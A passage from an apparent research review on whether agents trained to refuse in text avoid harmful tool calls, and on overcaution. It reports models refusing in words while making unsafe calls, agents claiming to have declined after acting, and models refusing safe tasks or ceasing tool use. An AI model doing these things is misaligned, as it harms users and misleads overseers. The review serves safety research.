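No published experiment seems to train agents on paraphrases and functional variants separately and compare the results. The available evidence mostly favors changing the substance of the examples, but wording also matters. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested Llama Guard 3, a model that scores the safety of responses, on many versions of the same refusal, including one in the voice of a pirate. The average score stayed close to 1 for every version, but on particular prompts a rewording could change the score by more than 0.9. A developer who used such a model's scores to train an agent could therefore be rewarding certain phrasing rather than the refusal itself.

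Kim and Kim tested rewording in the model's responses, not in the scenarios. They replaced the stock apology in their training examples with 15 different refusals and kept the explanations. Models trained on these examples answered more harmless questions than those trained with the single apology, but fewer than those trained on the explanations alone. The new phrasings prevented the models from relying on one sentence, but every example still opened with a refusal.

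There is stronger evidence for adding benign twins, which are harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) added pairs of prompts about the same event or institution, where one asked for a factual explanation and the other asked the model to persuade people. Because each pair shared a topic, the models could not succeed by learning which subjects to avoid. They needlessly refused far fewer similar prompts and still refused harmful ones at a high rate. Verifying the pairs brought no significant further improvement. The study used only text prompts, without tools.

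With a fixed budget, the developer of the server agent should probably write a few paraphrases and spend most of the effort on functional variants and twins. Varied background instructions and unused tool descriptions would take little work to add, and they produced a small gain for Kutasov and colleagues.

### What a generator can miss

A generated variant reflects the generator's definition of the hazard. Loye and colleagues compared generated checklists with human-revised versions, using 200 training scenarios. The revised versions were generally stricter, mainly because people had corrected criteria that were too vague or permissive. An agent trained on the unrevised checklists could learn the same permissiveness from thousands of examples.

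The generator may also refuse to write about the most severe hazards. Loye and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write transcripts for one of their comparisons because GPT-5.1's interface blocked such requests more often. Peng and colleagues list a generator's safety training as one possible reason more capable generators did not consistently help. A developer could therefore end up with fewer variants of the worst outcomes than of milder ones.

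Generated examples may also share a style that becomes a new surface feature. In the movie review study, BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. This did little harm because both groups contained equal numbers of good and bad reviews. Joshi and He found a harmful case, in which the edited data strengthened an existing link between negation and contradiction. Accuracy on sentences where a negation was misleading fell from 57.5% to 49.6%.

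A developer who generates the hazardous scenarios but takes the benign ones from real server logs would create the same problem, because the agent could infer the right answer from the style. Having one generator write both and matching their lengths would help. The agent might still learn to be careful only in scenarios that look artificial. Loye and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by telling their generator to use natural names and avoid placeholders such as "TestCorp123".

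Even realistic and varied scenarios may not be enough if safe behaviour depends closely on the task. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. Their agents included a simulated drone and a language model that worked with customer records. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks.

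They also proved a version of this for a simple control problem, in which a task is a matrix *Q* and the learner has to find the best controller *K*(*Q*). They compared how much the controller can change when the task changes slightly, a quantity called the *Lipschitz constant*:

Lip(*K*) = the largest value of ‖*K*(*Q*) − *K*(*Q′*)‖ / ‖*Q* − *Q′*‖ over pairs of different tasks.

Under certain conditions, this number can be arbitrarily larger for controllers that must also withstand disturbances. Knowing the safe controller for one task then helps less in finding the safe controller for a similar one. Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough. They suggest looking for representations that simplify the relation between a task and its safe execution. A pretrained model's concept of irreversible harm might be such a representation, though their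 experiment with a language model shows that pretraining does not remove the problem.

Varying the three deletion examples will not produce an example of a leaked password. Someone has to add that kind of harm, either by listing it or by prompting a generator for other kinds of harm. Loye and colleagues sometimes left the risk category blank so that GPT-5.1 could generate one. A model trained on text about password leaks would probably generate them as examples. It is less likely to generate harms with few precedents, such as a group of agents planning a break-in on an improvised message board. Loye and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may fail on new attacks outside the grid.

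## Whether refusals learned in text carry over to tool calls

Suppose the developer of the server agent trains it on a few written refusals, in which a user asks it to delete the production database and it declines. The agent then goes back to working at a command line. If it learned a concept of harm from the refusals, it should also avoid running the deletion command, which would do the same damage. If it learned only how to word a refusal, such as by opening with an apology, it may run the command anyway.

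A language model calls a tool by writing structured text that names the tool and its inputs, and other software then runs the call. The same network writes both refusals and tool calls, so learning to refuse in text could also make the model hold back from harmful calls. But a habit of apologizing would not prevent a harmful call, because a tool call has no place for an apology.

### Refused in chat, carried out with a tool

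In *Mind the GAP* (2026), Cartagena and Teixeira gave models each harmful request once in plain chat and once with tools available. Every model they tested was less safe with tools than its refusals in chat suggested. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues made a similar comparison with five open models and looked inside the networks for a cause.

The study used 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request came in three versions: plain chat, chat with tools, and chat with tools plus jailbreak-style pressure. The tools included one for wire transfers and one for patient records. A program checked every call for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or leaving an approval field blank. It flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of the runs with harmless requests, so false alarms explain little of the result.

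The table shows how often each model made an unsafe call. The fourth column isn't in the paper but follows from its figures.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests it refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests it did not refuse in chat | Unsafe calls on refused requests, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% | 35% |
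| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% | 11% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% | 10% |

Refusing a request in chat did not reliably prevent a model from carrying it out with a tool. Qwen refused about as many requests as Llama but was more than twice as likely to carry out the ones it had refused. Still, every model made fewer unsafe calls on requests it had refused in chat than on the others, so restraint did carry over to some extent, though the refused requests may also have been more obviously harmful. Command-R's low figures are weaker evidence of safety than they appear, because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

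Some models refused a request in text but made a tool call to carry it out in the same turn. When a user asked Gemma to "quietly pull a patient's full record" without an access request, Gemma wrote that it could not do this, cited privacy law and asked for the patient's ID. It also called the records tool with a made-up ID and requested the protected health information.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of the tools, because the wording of the prompts changed too. The chat prompts never mentioned tools, while the other prompts often named the tool to use. A model might comply with some of the requests it had refused if someone reworded them and asked again in chat. Gupta and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

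A system prompt with explicit safety reminders reduced unsafe calls on refused requests for every model. Compared with a neutral prompt, the rate fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 37% to 11% for Llama, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

### Restoring the refusal signal

Earlier research had found that a single direction in a chat model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses. Gupta and colleagues estimated that direction from chat prompts. At a given layer, let *μ*(harmful) and *μ*(benign) be the average activity just before the model starts its response to each kind of prompt. The direction is

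*r* = (*μ*(harmful) − *μ*(benign)) / ‖*μ*(harmful) − *μ*(benign)‖,

and the refusal signal for a prompt with activity *x* is the projection *r·x*.

The signal was significantly weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, all except Llama. A weak signal predicted unsafe calls in all five. Between a prompt that led to an unsafe call and one that didn't, the signal was weaker for the first 76% to 86% of the time.

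To test whether the weak signal caused the unsafe calls, the researchers raised it to its value for the matching chat prompt. This prevented only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models, and 90% in Gemma, which had made few to begin with. Where an unsafe call was prevented, the model usually called no tool. When a model still made a call, it was unsafe 80% to 96% of the time. Strengthening the signal further could remove nearly all unsafe calls, but only at strengths that also removed most harmless calls or made the output incoherent. The signal seems to affect whether a model calls a tool more than whether the call is safe, so strengthening it produces something like the freeze rule.

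However, the experiment may have used the wrong direction. Removing it should make a model refuse less in chat, but Qwen and Gemma refused more. Only Command-R's direction passed a standard check that removing it leaves harmless responses largely unchanged. Restoring the signal in Command-R prevented about a third of roughly 36 unsafe calls. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that one number controls refusal in both chat and tool calls, but a better measure of the signal might explain more of the gap.

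### Training on written refusals alone

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) studied a case closer to the developer's situation in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They trained models on written refusals and counted the models' tool calls before and after training.

The seven open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters each, had one tool, which fetched a web page. Each harmful request gave a web address and asked the model to use that page for one of 296 harmful purposes. The harmless version asked for a summary of the same page. Before the extra training, the models fetched the page for 8% to 90% of the harmful requests and at least 95% of the harmless ones. In about a third of the fetches for harmful requests, the model also wrote a refusal in the same turn.

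The training set paired 80 other harmful requests with short refusals and 80 harmless instructions with ordinary answers. None of it involved tools. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment without any training, in which the researchers shifted each model's activity along a direction associated with written refusal.

| Model | Harmful requests on which it called the tool, before and after training | Harmless requests on which it called the tool, after training | Change in harmful calls from shifting the refusal direction |
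|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% → 28.4% | 95.9% | −71.4 points |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% → 29.7% | 94.9% | −33.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% → 50.7% | 99.0% | −5.8 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% → 28.0% | 80.7% | Inconclusive |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% → 99.0% | 100.0% | +11.9 points |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% → 0.0% | 0.0% | Inconclusive |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% → 0.0% | 0.0% | Inconclusive |

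In the first three models, restraint carried over from text to tool calls, and the models still made nearly all of their harmless calls. This is surprising because the 80 refusals were copies of just eight short texts, which offered little to learn besides their wording. The models must have connected those texts to something that also influenced their tool calls. A few examples can therefore affect behavior more broadly than the memorization view would suggest.

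The same training failed in other models. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool altogether. All 160 training examples, including the harmless ones, had plain text answers, so these two models may have learned never to use a tool. Qwen produced repeated fragments of tool calls.

The last column may explain why the results differ. Among the first three models, training reduced harmful calls most where shifting the refusal direction had reduced them most, and Qwen's harmful calls increased in both experiments. Four models are too few to establish this pattern, but if it holds, a developer could check how closely a model's written refusals and tool calls are linked before relying on text-only training.

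Nawal and colleagues treat the training experiment as a pilot because they used one set of training settings and one random seed for each model. Another reason for caution is that the test requests, though new, came from the same collection as the training requests, so the experiment did not test kinds of harm that were absent from training. The only harmless task tested after training was summarizing a page, which a model could have recognized by the word "summarize". Fetching a page also changes nothing, unlike deleting a database. Even the models that improved most still fetched the page for more than a quarter of the harmful requests.

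A model that makes fewer tool calls may not be safer, because it can still give harmful answers from memory. Before any extra training, Mistral-7B called the tool on only 7.8% of harmful requests, but when it made no call, it gave a harmful answer 64.5% of the time. The researchers report only tool calls for the trained models, so the models' answers may have improved less than their calls did.

### Tools can also weaken written refusals

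Models using tools can fail to refuse even when the harm is in their written answer. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that take both images and text. The models received harmful requests, such as a photograph of a pickpocket with the question "How can I do this?" They answered with and without tools for zooming, labeling images, reading text and running code, none of which could cause the harm in question.

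With tools, the models failed to refuse 5.7 percentage points more often on average. Every model, including recent commercial ones, got worse on all three benchmarks. GPT-5.4's average failure rate rose from 14.6% to 16.8%, Claude Opus 4.7's rose from 20.8% to 25.5%, and GLM-5V-Turbo's rose by 12.6 points.

The study is a useful check on the work by Gupta and colleagues because it kept the harmful request the same in both conditions. The researchers also varied the system prompts for five commercial models. Tools raised failures by about 4 points whether the prompts were minimal or detailed, while the style of the prompts changed failures by half a point at most. Tools therefore weaken refusals even when the wording of the request stays the same, but the effect is much smaller than the largest gaps Gupta and colleagues found.

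Takehi and colleagues suggest that the harmful request gets buried as tool results accumulate. In support of this, repeating the request and image just before the final answer reduced refusal failures by 7.6% on average. The content of the results seemed to matter less, since a fake zoom tool that returned the original image led to almost the same failure rate as a real one (34.2% and 34.0%). Runs with more tool calls also had more failures, but this is weaker evidence because a model that was going to refuse anyway would probably make fewer tool calls.

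Tools also reduced the share of successful refusals that opened by directly declining, from 55.6% to 37.4%. About half of the refusals with tools opened by describing the image. Kim and Kim found that an apology at the start of a response strongly affected what followed. If a model's restraint depends on how its reply begins, opening with something other than a refusal, such as an image description or a tool call, could weaken that restraint.

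### Robots trained only on safe demonstrations

The gap can be wider when a model learns to act without any examples of refusing. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained four robot controllers, built on models that had learned from images and text, on 1,000 demonstrations of safe tasks. They then tested the controllers on matched unsafe tasks that needed nearly the same movements. For example, a robot that had learned to insert an object into a harmless slot might be told to insert a metal utensil into a power socket.

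As the robots got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the unsafe ones. By the end of training, a model called π₀ completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the unsafe ones. On a real robot arm, the rates were 46.0% and 39.6%. In one pair of tasks, it handed over a safe object in 89% of trials and handed a dangerous one to a baby mannequin in 82%.

Completion rates can also make a robot look careful when it is only clumsy, so the researchers recorded how often a robot reached the point where harm was imminent, even if it then dropped the object. In simulation, π₀ reached that point in 61% of unsafe trials, nearly twice as often as it completed the task.

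These demonstrations gave the robots no reason to infer a safety rule, because none showed anyone giving up something tempting to stay safe. So the result is more a warning about training on safe behavior in general than a test of refusals learned in text. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well the underlying models refused in text before they learned to control a robot.

They then added an equal number of demonstrations in which the robot received an unsafe instruction, moved towards the object and withdrew. The robots went from completing 33% of unsafe tasks to 4% in simulation, and from 39.6% to 0.4% on the real arm. On average, they did no worse on safe tasks. The remaining failures in simulation were mostly on tasks whose safe and unsafe versions looked or sounded alike, such as handing something to a baby. Chen and colleagues conclude that the robots had partly learned surface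 patterns. The added demonstrations also used the same kinds of scenario as the tests, so the experiment doesn't show whether refusals learned in action generalize to new hazards.

### Three explanations for the gap

One explanation is that developers teach refusal mostly in conversations, so the model has too few examples of holding back while using tools. The robot results support this, since unsafe actions nearly disappeared once the robots had examples of withdrawing. The small gain that Kutasov and colleagues got by adding tool definitions to chat training also supports it. But three of the models in *Before Retrieval Begins* improved without any tools in training, so examples with tools are not always necessary.

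Another explanation is that the model's refusal signal is weaker when it chooses an action. This fits the measurements by Gupta and colleagues and the benefit of repeating the original request. It is also compatible with the first explanation, because the signal could be weak due to a lack of training with tools. The mixed results from restoring the signal suggest that its weakness is only part of the cause, or that the researchers measured the signal poorly.

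The model may also fail to foresee what its action will do. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) calls this *consequence-blindness* and argues that safety training makes models rely too much on how risky a request sounds, as opposed to how risky its outcome would be. Such a model would refuse requests that sound alarming but carry out a routine command that does serious damage.

Failure to foresee harm cannot explain much of what Gupta's group found. The improper purpose was often explicit in the harmful requests they tested, and Gemma described the privacy violation while committing it. This explanation is more plausible for the server agent, whose user only wants a full disk cleared.

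Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, studied cases closer to that one. In one of their scenarios, a user asks for help with a nearly full disk and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. The researchers collected 328 simulated runs that contained a risky action and tested nine models on each in three ways:

- When the researchers described the situation and action in general terms and asked whether the action was risky, every model said yes more than 98% of the time.
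- When a model read the full record of the run, it recognized the risk 78.2% of the time on average.
- When a model took over just before the risky action, it continued safely only 13.3% of the time on average.

The drop from 98% to 78% suggests that models sometimes fail to recognize danger in a detailed situation. The much larger drop to 13% suggests that they often act against what they would say if asked. The gap between recognizing risks and avoiding them was not noticeably smaller in more capable models, although all nine models date from early 2025 or before.

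These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Every case in the first two tests was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The third test counted a run as safe only if it got the highest of four safety scores. Recognizing a mistake in a finished record is also easier than foreseeing it.

Another experiment partly answers that last objection. Tang and colleagues had a second copy of the same model criticize each action before the agent took it, working from a general description of the situation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of safe runs rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, so the model could anticipate most of the risks when its task was to look for them. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) reports a similar result for multimodal models that overlooked hidden dangers. They usually missed at least 20% fewer when given a written safety policy for the relevant kind of hazard. But such a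 policy specifies what to look for, which an agent facing a new hazard would not know.

### Results that would separate them

To test whether an agent takes harmful actions because it doesn't foresee the harm, a developer could tell it, just before each action, exactly what the action will do ("this deletes the only copy of the customer records"). The developer should describe harmless actions just as plainly ("this deletes a spare copy, and a tested backup exists"), so that the descriptions don't serve as warnings. If the agent then stops taking harmful actions but still takes harmless ones, it had failed to foresee the harm. If it still deletes the customer records, lack of foresight is not the cause.

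In the remaining cases, the developer could restore the refusal signal, using only models in which that signal has been shown to control refusal in chat. If this prevents the harmful calls without affecting harmless ones, a weak signal is the immediate cause. Nobody has produced that result yet.

Testing whether missing examples are the problem requires new training. Nawal and colleagues propose comparing models trained on written refusals, on withheld tool calls and on both, with the same amount of data for each. The most informative version for the server agent would train only on examples about destroyed data and then test tool calls that leak passwords. If the models trained on withheld calls avoid the leaks much better than those trained on written refusals, the latter lacked practice at withholding tool calls, and a few such examples would help with other kinds of harm too. If both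 groups avoid the leaks equally well and still make harmless calls, written refusals would have been enough to teach a concept of harm that governs actions. If both groups avoid only deletions, the main problem is generalizing from one kind of harm to another, and adding tool calls to the training data would not solve it.

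## Whether a few penalties make the agent too cautious

Two of the models that Nawal and colleagues trained on written refusals stopped calling their tool altogether, even for harmless requests. Other methods caused milder overcaution. The safety-tuned models of Bianchi and colleagues hesitated over harmless prompts, and the blocker that Kenton and colleagues added to their grid-world agents probably raised false alarms. Simple arithmetic shows another reason why an agent that learns from a few severe penalties may overreact.

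### When acting is worth the risk

Suppose an agent gains *R* if an action goes well, loses *C* if it ends in catastrophe, and gets nothing for refusing. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, acting has an expected value of

(1 − *p*)*R* − *pC*,

which is positive only if

*p* < *R*/(*R* + *C*).

With *R* = 1 and *C* = 999, the limit is 0.1%. The agent should then refuse an action that is 99.8% safe.

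The agent has to estimate *p* from experience. A standard starting point is *Laplace's rule*, which adds one to the number of catastrophes and two to the number of cases. After three penalized cases and *b* harmless cases that look similar, the estimate is

4/(5 + *b*).

That comes to 80% with no harmless look-alikes and falls below 0.1% only once *b* exceeds 3,995. This threshold rises with the penalty.

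| Loss from a catastrophe (gain from success = 1) | Acting pays if *p* is below | Harmless look-alikes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 36 |
| 99 | 1% | 396 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 3,996 |
| 999,999 | 0.0001% | 3,999,996 |

Neural networks do not do these calculations, and a pretrained model starts with better information than Laplace's rule assumes. If an agent began as though it had seen 9,999 harmless deletions and one catastrophe, three penalties would raise its estimate of the risk per deletion to only 0.04%, and it would keep deleting. But the table shows why a developer who increases the penalty also needs more harmless examples, which the agent won't collect by itself once it stops acting.

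The harmless examples also have to teach the agent what makes a case harmless. An agent that treats all deletions alike will start deleting after 3,996 harmless ones, even when there is no backup. An agent that checks for backups can keep two separate estimates of the risk. All three cases it saw without a backup were catastrophes, so its estimate for those stays at 80% and it refuses. It has seen no catastrophes with a tested backup, so that estimate falls below 0.1% after 999 examples. Benign twins that differ from the penalized cases only in the backup encourage the agent to keep these estimates separate. Harmless examples without that contrast make it less cautious in general.

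### Refusing because of a word

Some over-caution has little to do with uncertainty about risk. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, along with 200 unsafe questions. One pair asks about killing a Python process and killing a person. Llama 2, Meta's July 2023 chat model, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6% with its original system prompt. It would not say where to buy a can of coke. It also fully refused 24 of 25 questions about violent or illegal-sounding acts in a safe setting, such as a video game, although it mostly recognized that the setting was safe.

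Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to *lexical overfitting*, or excessive sensitivity to particular words. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of the safe questions, mostly ones about the private details of fictional characters, and it refused all but one of the unsafe questions. So even in 2023, a model could be much less likely to refuse safe questions without being less safe.

Those models are long out of date, but Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, found that warning language alone can still make an agent abstain. The effect varied widely between models and settings. Telling agents to put caution first made them more likely to abandon legitimate work because of an unfounded warning.

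An agent with this problem has learned something close to the command rule. It can refuse safe tasks that contain its trigger words and carry out dangerous tasks that don't.

### Safer and less helpful

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on over-caution in agents. It uses ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which one language model acts as the agent, another simulates its tools, and a third scores the result. Most of the tasks are legitimate requests with a hidden risk. For example, one user asks the agent to free as much disk space as possible, and another asks it to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without saying by how much. Refusing is rarely the best response and can itself do harm, such as when a user asks the agent to send firefighters to a burning building.

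The scorer rates safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 3. ToolEmu's instructions for scoring helpfulness were essentially about whether the agent had completed the task safely, so Plaut removed all references to safety from them.

To get training data, he had 27 models attempt every task, then paired attempts at the same task whose scores differed by at least 2 points. He split the tasks at random into 72 for training and 72 for testing, and used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. He repeated this with three different splits. He used two models as scorers, and when one had scored a model's training data, the other scored that model's test results.

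Developers had already given all four models safety training, yet the models scored poorly on safety at the start. They usually acted at the first opportunity. When asked for the larger dose, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a number and entered it in the patient's record.

The table averages Plaut's published test scores over the four models and both scorers, for the training setting that let the models change most.

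| Extra training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

Safety training raised safety on unseen tasks by about one point, a large gain on a three-point scale, and lowered helpfulness by about three quarters of a point. When Plaut then trained the models for helpfulness, they kept most of the safety gain, on average 84% of the difference in safety between the safety-only and helpfulness-only models. When he reversed the order, they kept almost none of the helpfulness gain.

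This persistence suggests that later training may not erase an agent's restraint, but the helpfulness training used here may have been too weak to do so. On its own, it barely changed helpfulness (2.22 before, 2.21 after). Plaut doubts that the training was ineffective in general but says he has not ruled it out.

Across all the training configurations, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness. A linear fit explained 77% of the variation. Training on both scores at once produced the same tradeoff.

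The line is surprising because the training data did not require a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. The two scores were almost uncorrelated across the attempts in the data (*R*² = 0.01), and some models did well on both. GPT-5.1, for example, averaged 2.35 for safety and 2.54 for helpfulness over all 144 tasks. An agent can usually earn full marks on both by using its tools to find out what is safe and then acting.

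The trade-off may have arisen because the combined training had too little data. Its two datasets had 2,093 and 3,580 pairs, compared with 11,073 and 13,380 for training on safety alone. Plaut leaves open whether the cause is the lack of data, DPO, or something more basic about safety and helpfulness. He also tested only one training method on one benchmark.

Some of the drop in helpfulness came from better behavior. When Qwen guessed the dose, it scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. The second response is plainly better, despite its lower helpfulness score. But offering the user clear options usually earns a 2 for helpfulness, and the safety-trained models averaged 1.48, so they must often have done worse than that. The averages don't show how often they simply refused.

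The experiment also doesn't show whether three penalties would make the server agent too cautious. It used thousands of preference pairs, and it had no harmless versions of its tasks for comparison because ToolEmu's tasks have risks built in. The models became less helpful on risky tasks, but nobody measured how they behaved on safe ones.

### Refusals in context and in training

In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) placed up to 20 harmful requests, each followed by a short refusal, in an agent's conversation history. They then gave the agent a safe, ordinary task and recorded how often it refused.

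| Model | Needless refusals after 0 examples | After 3 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 8.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 2.8% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| Gemma4-4B | 15.7% | 19.1% | 20.8% |
| Gemma4-26B | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.8% |

After three example refusals, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model refused about one ordinary task in twelve, while Qwen3-30B hardly changed after 20. A few examples can therefore make a model too cautious, but they don't always. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model is the larger of the two and was among the worst affected.

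A model could resist over-caution and still be unsafe. After the 20 refusals, Qwen3-30B's safety rate on AgentHarm, a collection of explicitly harmful tasks for agents, fell from 63% to 22%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the refusal pattern confused the model.

These examples were in the model's context and didn't change its weights, so their effect would end with the conversation. A penalty in training does change the weights, so its effect carries over to every later task. It also doesn't show the agent a refusal to copy. The table therefore indicates how readily models overgeneralize from refusals, but it is poor evidence of how much three penalties would change their behavior.

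Sun and colleagues also tried fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on 18,749 examples, a mixture of refused harmful requests and harmless tasks completed with tools. Its safety rate on AgentHarm rose from 60.8% to 100%, but its accuracy fell from 64% to 17% on a test of long tool-using tasks and from 85.6% to 64.8% on a simpler tool test. They report that the model had become overly cautious and largely stopped calling tools.

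That training set included harmless examples, but they did not prevent the collapse. Lost skill, and not only caution, may explain the low accuracy, because fine-tuning on someone else's transcripts can damage a model's ability to use tools. The dataset's creators had reported little loss of usefulness, but they measured it on the harmless half of AgentHarm, whose tasks are easier. A developer who checks for over-caution only on simple tasks could miss most of it.

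Agents became safer after they had completed 20 routine tasks earlier in the conversation. Their safety rate on the harmful requests that Sun and colleagues wrote rose by 9 to 52 percentage points, depending on the model. Their accuracy with tools hardly changed on average, so an agent can become more careful without becoming less useful. The researchers suspect that routine tasks bring out an "agent persona" that takes more care.

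### Most agents still act too readily

The agents that companies release more often fail by acting when they shouldn't than by being too cautious. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail of the instructions, tools or environment, which makes acting right in one and wrong in the other. The models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed, but correctly held back on only 59.1% of those they should have declined. Some of the failures to complete tasks were probably due to a lack of skill, so needless refusals were rarer than the 80.6% figure suggests.

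No model got both tasks right in more than 59.5% of pairs. An agent that always refused or always acted would have scored zero on this measure. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

Liu and colleagues compared models from many developers and found that those better at acting were slightly worse at holding back, with a correlation of −0.25 across models and types of task. That corresponds to an *R*² of about 0.06, far below the 0.77 in Plaut's experiment. The two numbers measure different things, because Plaut compared versions of the same models after different training. But the weak correlation suggests that the steep trade-off he found came from how he trained his models and is not a general law about agents.

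### Remedies and what they cost

Benign twins are the most direct remedy because they show the agent which facts matter. They take work to write and check, and a faulty one is dangerous. If the backup in a scenario doesn't work, for example, the twin trains the agent to destroy data. Even sound twins may make an agent somewhat less safe, as the drop in GPT-5.5's overall safety score in the AgentBoundary experiments suggests.

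Asking for confirmation gives the agent a third choice. Suppose a question costs *k* and the person always answers correctly. Asking then has an expected value of

(1 − *p*)*R* − *k*,

so acting without asking is better only if *pC* is less than *k*. With *R* = 1, *C* = 999 and *k* = 0.1, the agent should act alone if the risk is below about 0.01%, refuse if it is above 90%, and ask in between. Without the option to ask, it would refuse whenever the risk was above 0.1%. Asking therefore replaces nearly all the needless refusals, but it also adds questions about actions with a risk between 0.01% and 0.1%, which the agent would otherwise have taken.

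When an agent asks for approval, the person may be asleep while the disk fills up, or may approve the hundredth request of the day without reading it. Anyone who wants the task finished also sees each question as a small failure. Asking only helps if the agent does it before acting. One agent that Liu and colleagues tested could cancel a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where agents should have held back, they took the action and then claimed to have declined.

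An option to quit is easier to add because it needs only a change to the prompt. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested this on the ToolEmu tasks in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*. As mentioned earlier, instructions to quit made agents safer on average and hardly less helpful. The instructions also told the agent not to quit if it still had a definitely safe action or could safely gather more information.

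Those averages hide large differences between models.

| Model | Tasks it quit | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

The option to quit helped only the models that used it, and it probably reduced helpfulness more than the scores show. Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned nearly three quarters of its tasks, yet its helpfulness score barely changed. Bonagiri and colleagues followed ToolEmu's scoring method, and Plaut later found that ToolEmu's original helpfulness instructions overlapped heavily with safety, so a model may have earned credit for stopping. Helpfulness scores were also low to begin with, so they had little room to fall on tasks the models were already handling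 badly. Like Plaut's study, this one includes no safe tasks, so it can't measure how often models quit needlessly.

### A failure to generalize or a fair price

Whether a needless refusal counts as a failure depends on what the agent could have known. If the server agent cannot find out whether a backup exists, refusing to delete the database is sensible, even if a backup turns up later. If the records it can see show a tested backup and the owner's written request, a refusal means it learned the wrong rule from its penalties. The developer sees the same refusal in both cases, so a useful benign twin has to put the deciding facts where the agent can find them.

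How much over-caution is worth accepting also depends on how often danger arises. Anthropic's search found about one severe transcript in 69 million. Suppose a developer could prevent all such incidents by accepting needless refusals in 1% of conversations. There would then be about 690,000 needless refusals for each incident prevented, which is worthwhile only if an incident is at least that many times as bad as a refusal. In the simulated hacking exercise where Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs, the same 1% would be well worth accepting, because it would prevent about 82 incidents for each needless refusal.

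Too much caution can also make an agent less safe in the long run, because developers may drop the training that caused it. Anthropic did this with the environments that seemed to make Mythos 5 lazy.

Ideally, an agent would be cautious only where the stakes are high. Current agents show little sign of this. In tests by Liu and colleagues, about half the tasks required the agent to make a change, such as deleting a file or sending an email, and the rest required only a report. The models correctly held back on 58.5% of the first kind and 61.8% of the second. An agent that had learned to avoid irreversible harm should have been noticeably more careful with the tasks that could cause it.

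## How to test avoidance on kinds of hazard left out of training

Most experiments on agents test new scenarios but not new kinds of hazard. Plaut randomly split tasks into 72 for training and 72 for testing, so tasks with the same risk could appear in both sets. Del Pinal and colleagues kept whole categories of harm out of training, but they studied chat models. No published study of tool-using agents seems to have left out entire hazard families in turn, although existing benchmarks contain much of the material needed to do so.

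### Training without one family

The experiment could go as follows:

1. Collect scenarios in which an agent might do severe harm, and group them into families by how the harm arises, such as destroying data, leaking credentials or spending money without approval.
2. Write a benign twin for each scenario.
3. Before any new training, record how often the agent takes the severe action in each family and how often it completes the twins.
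4. Train a copy of the agent on examples from every family except one.
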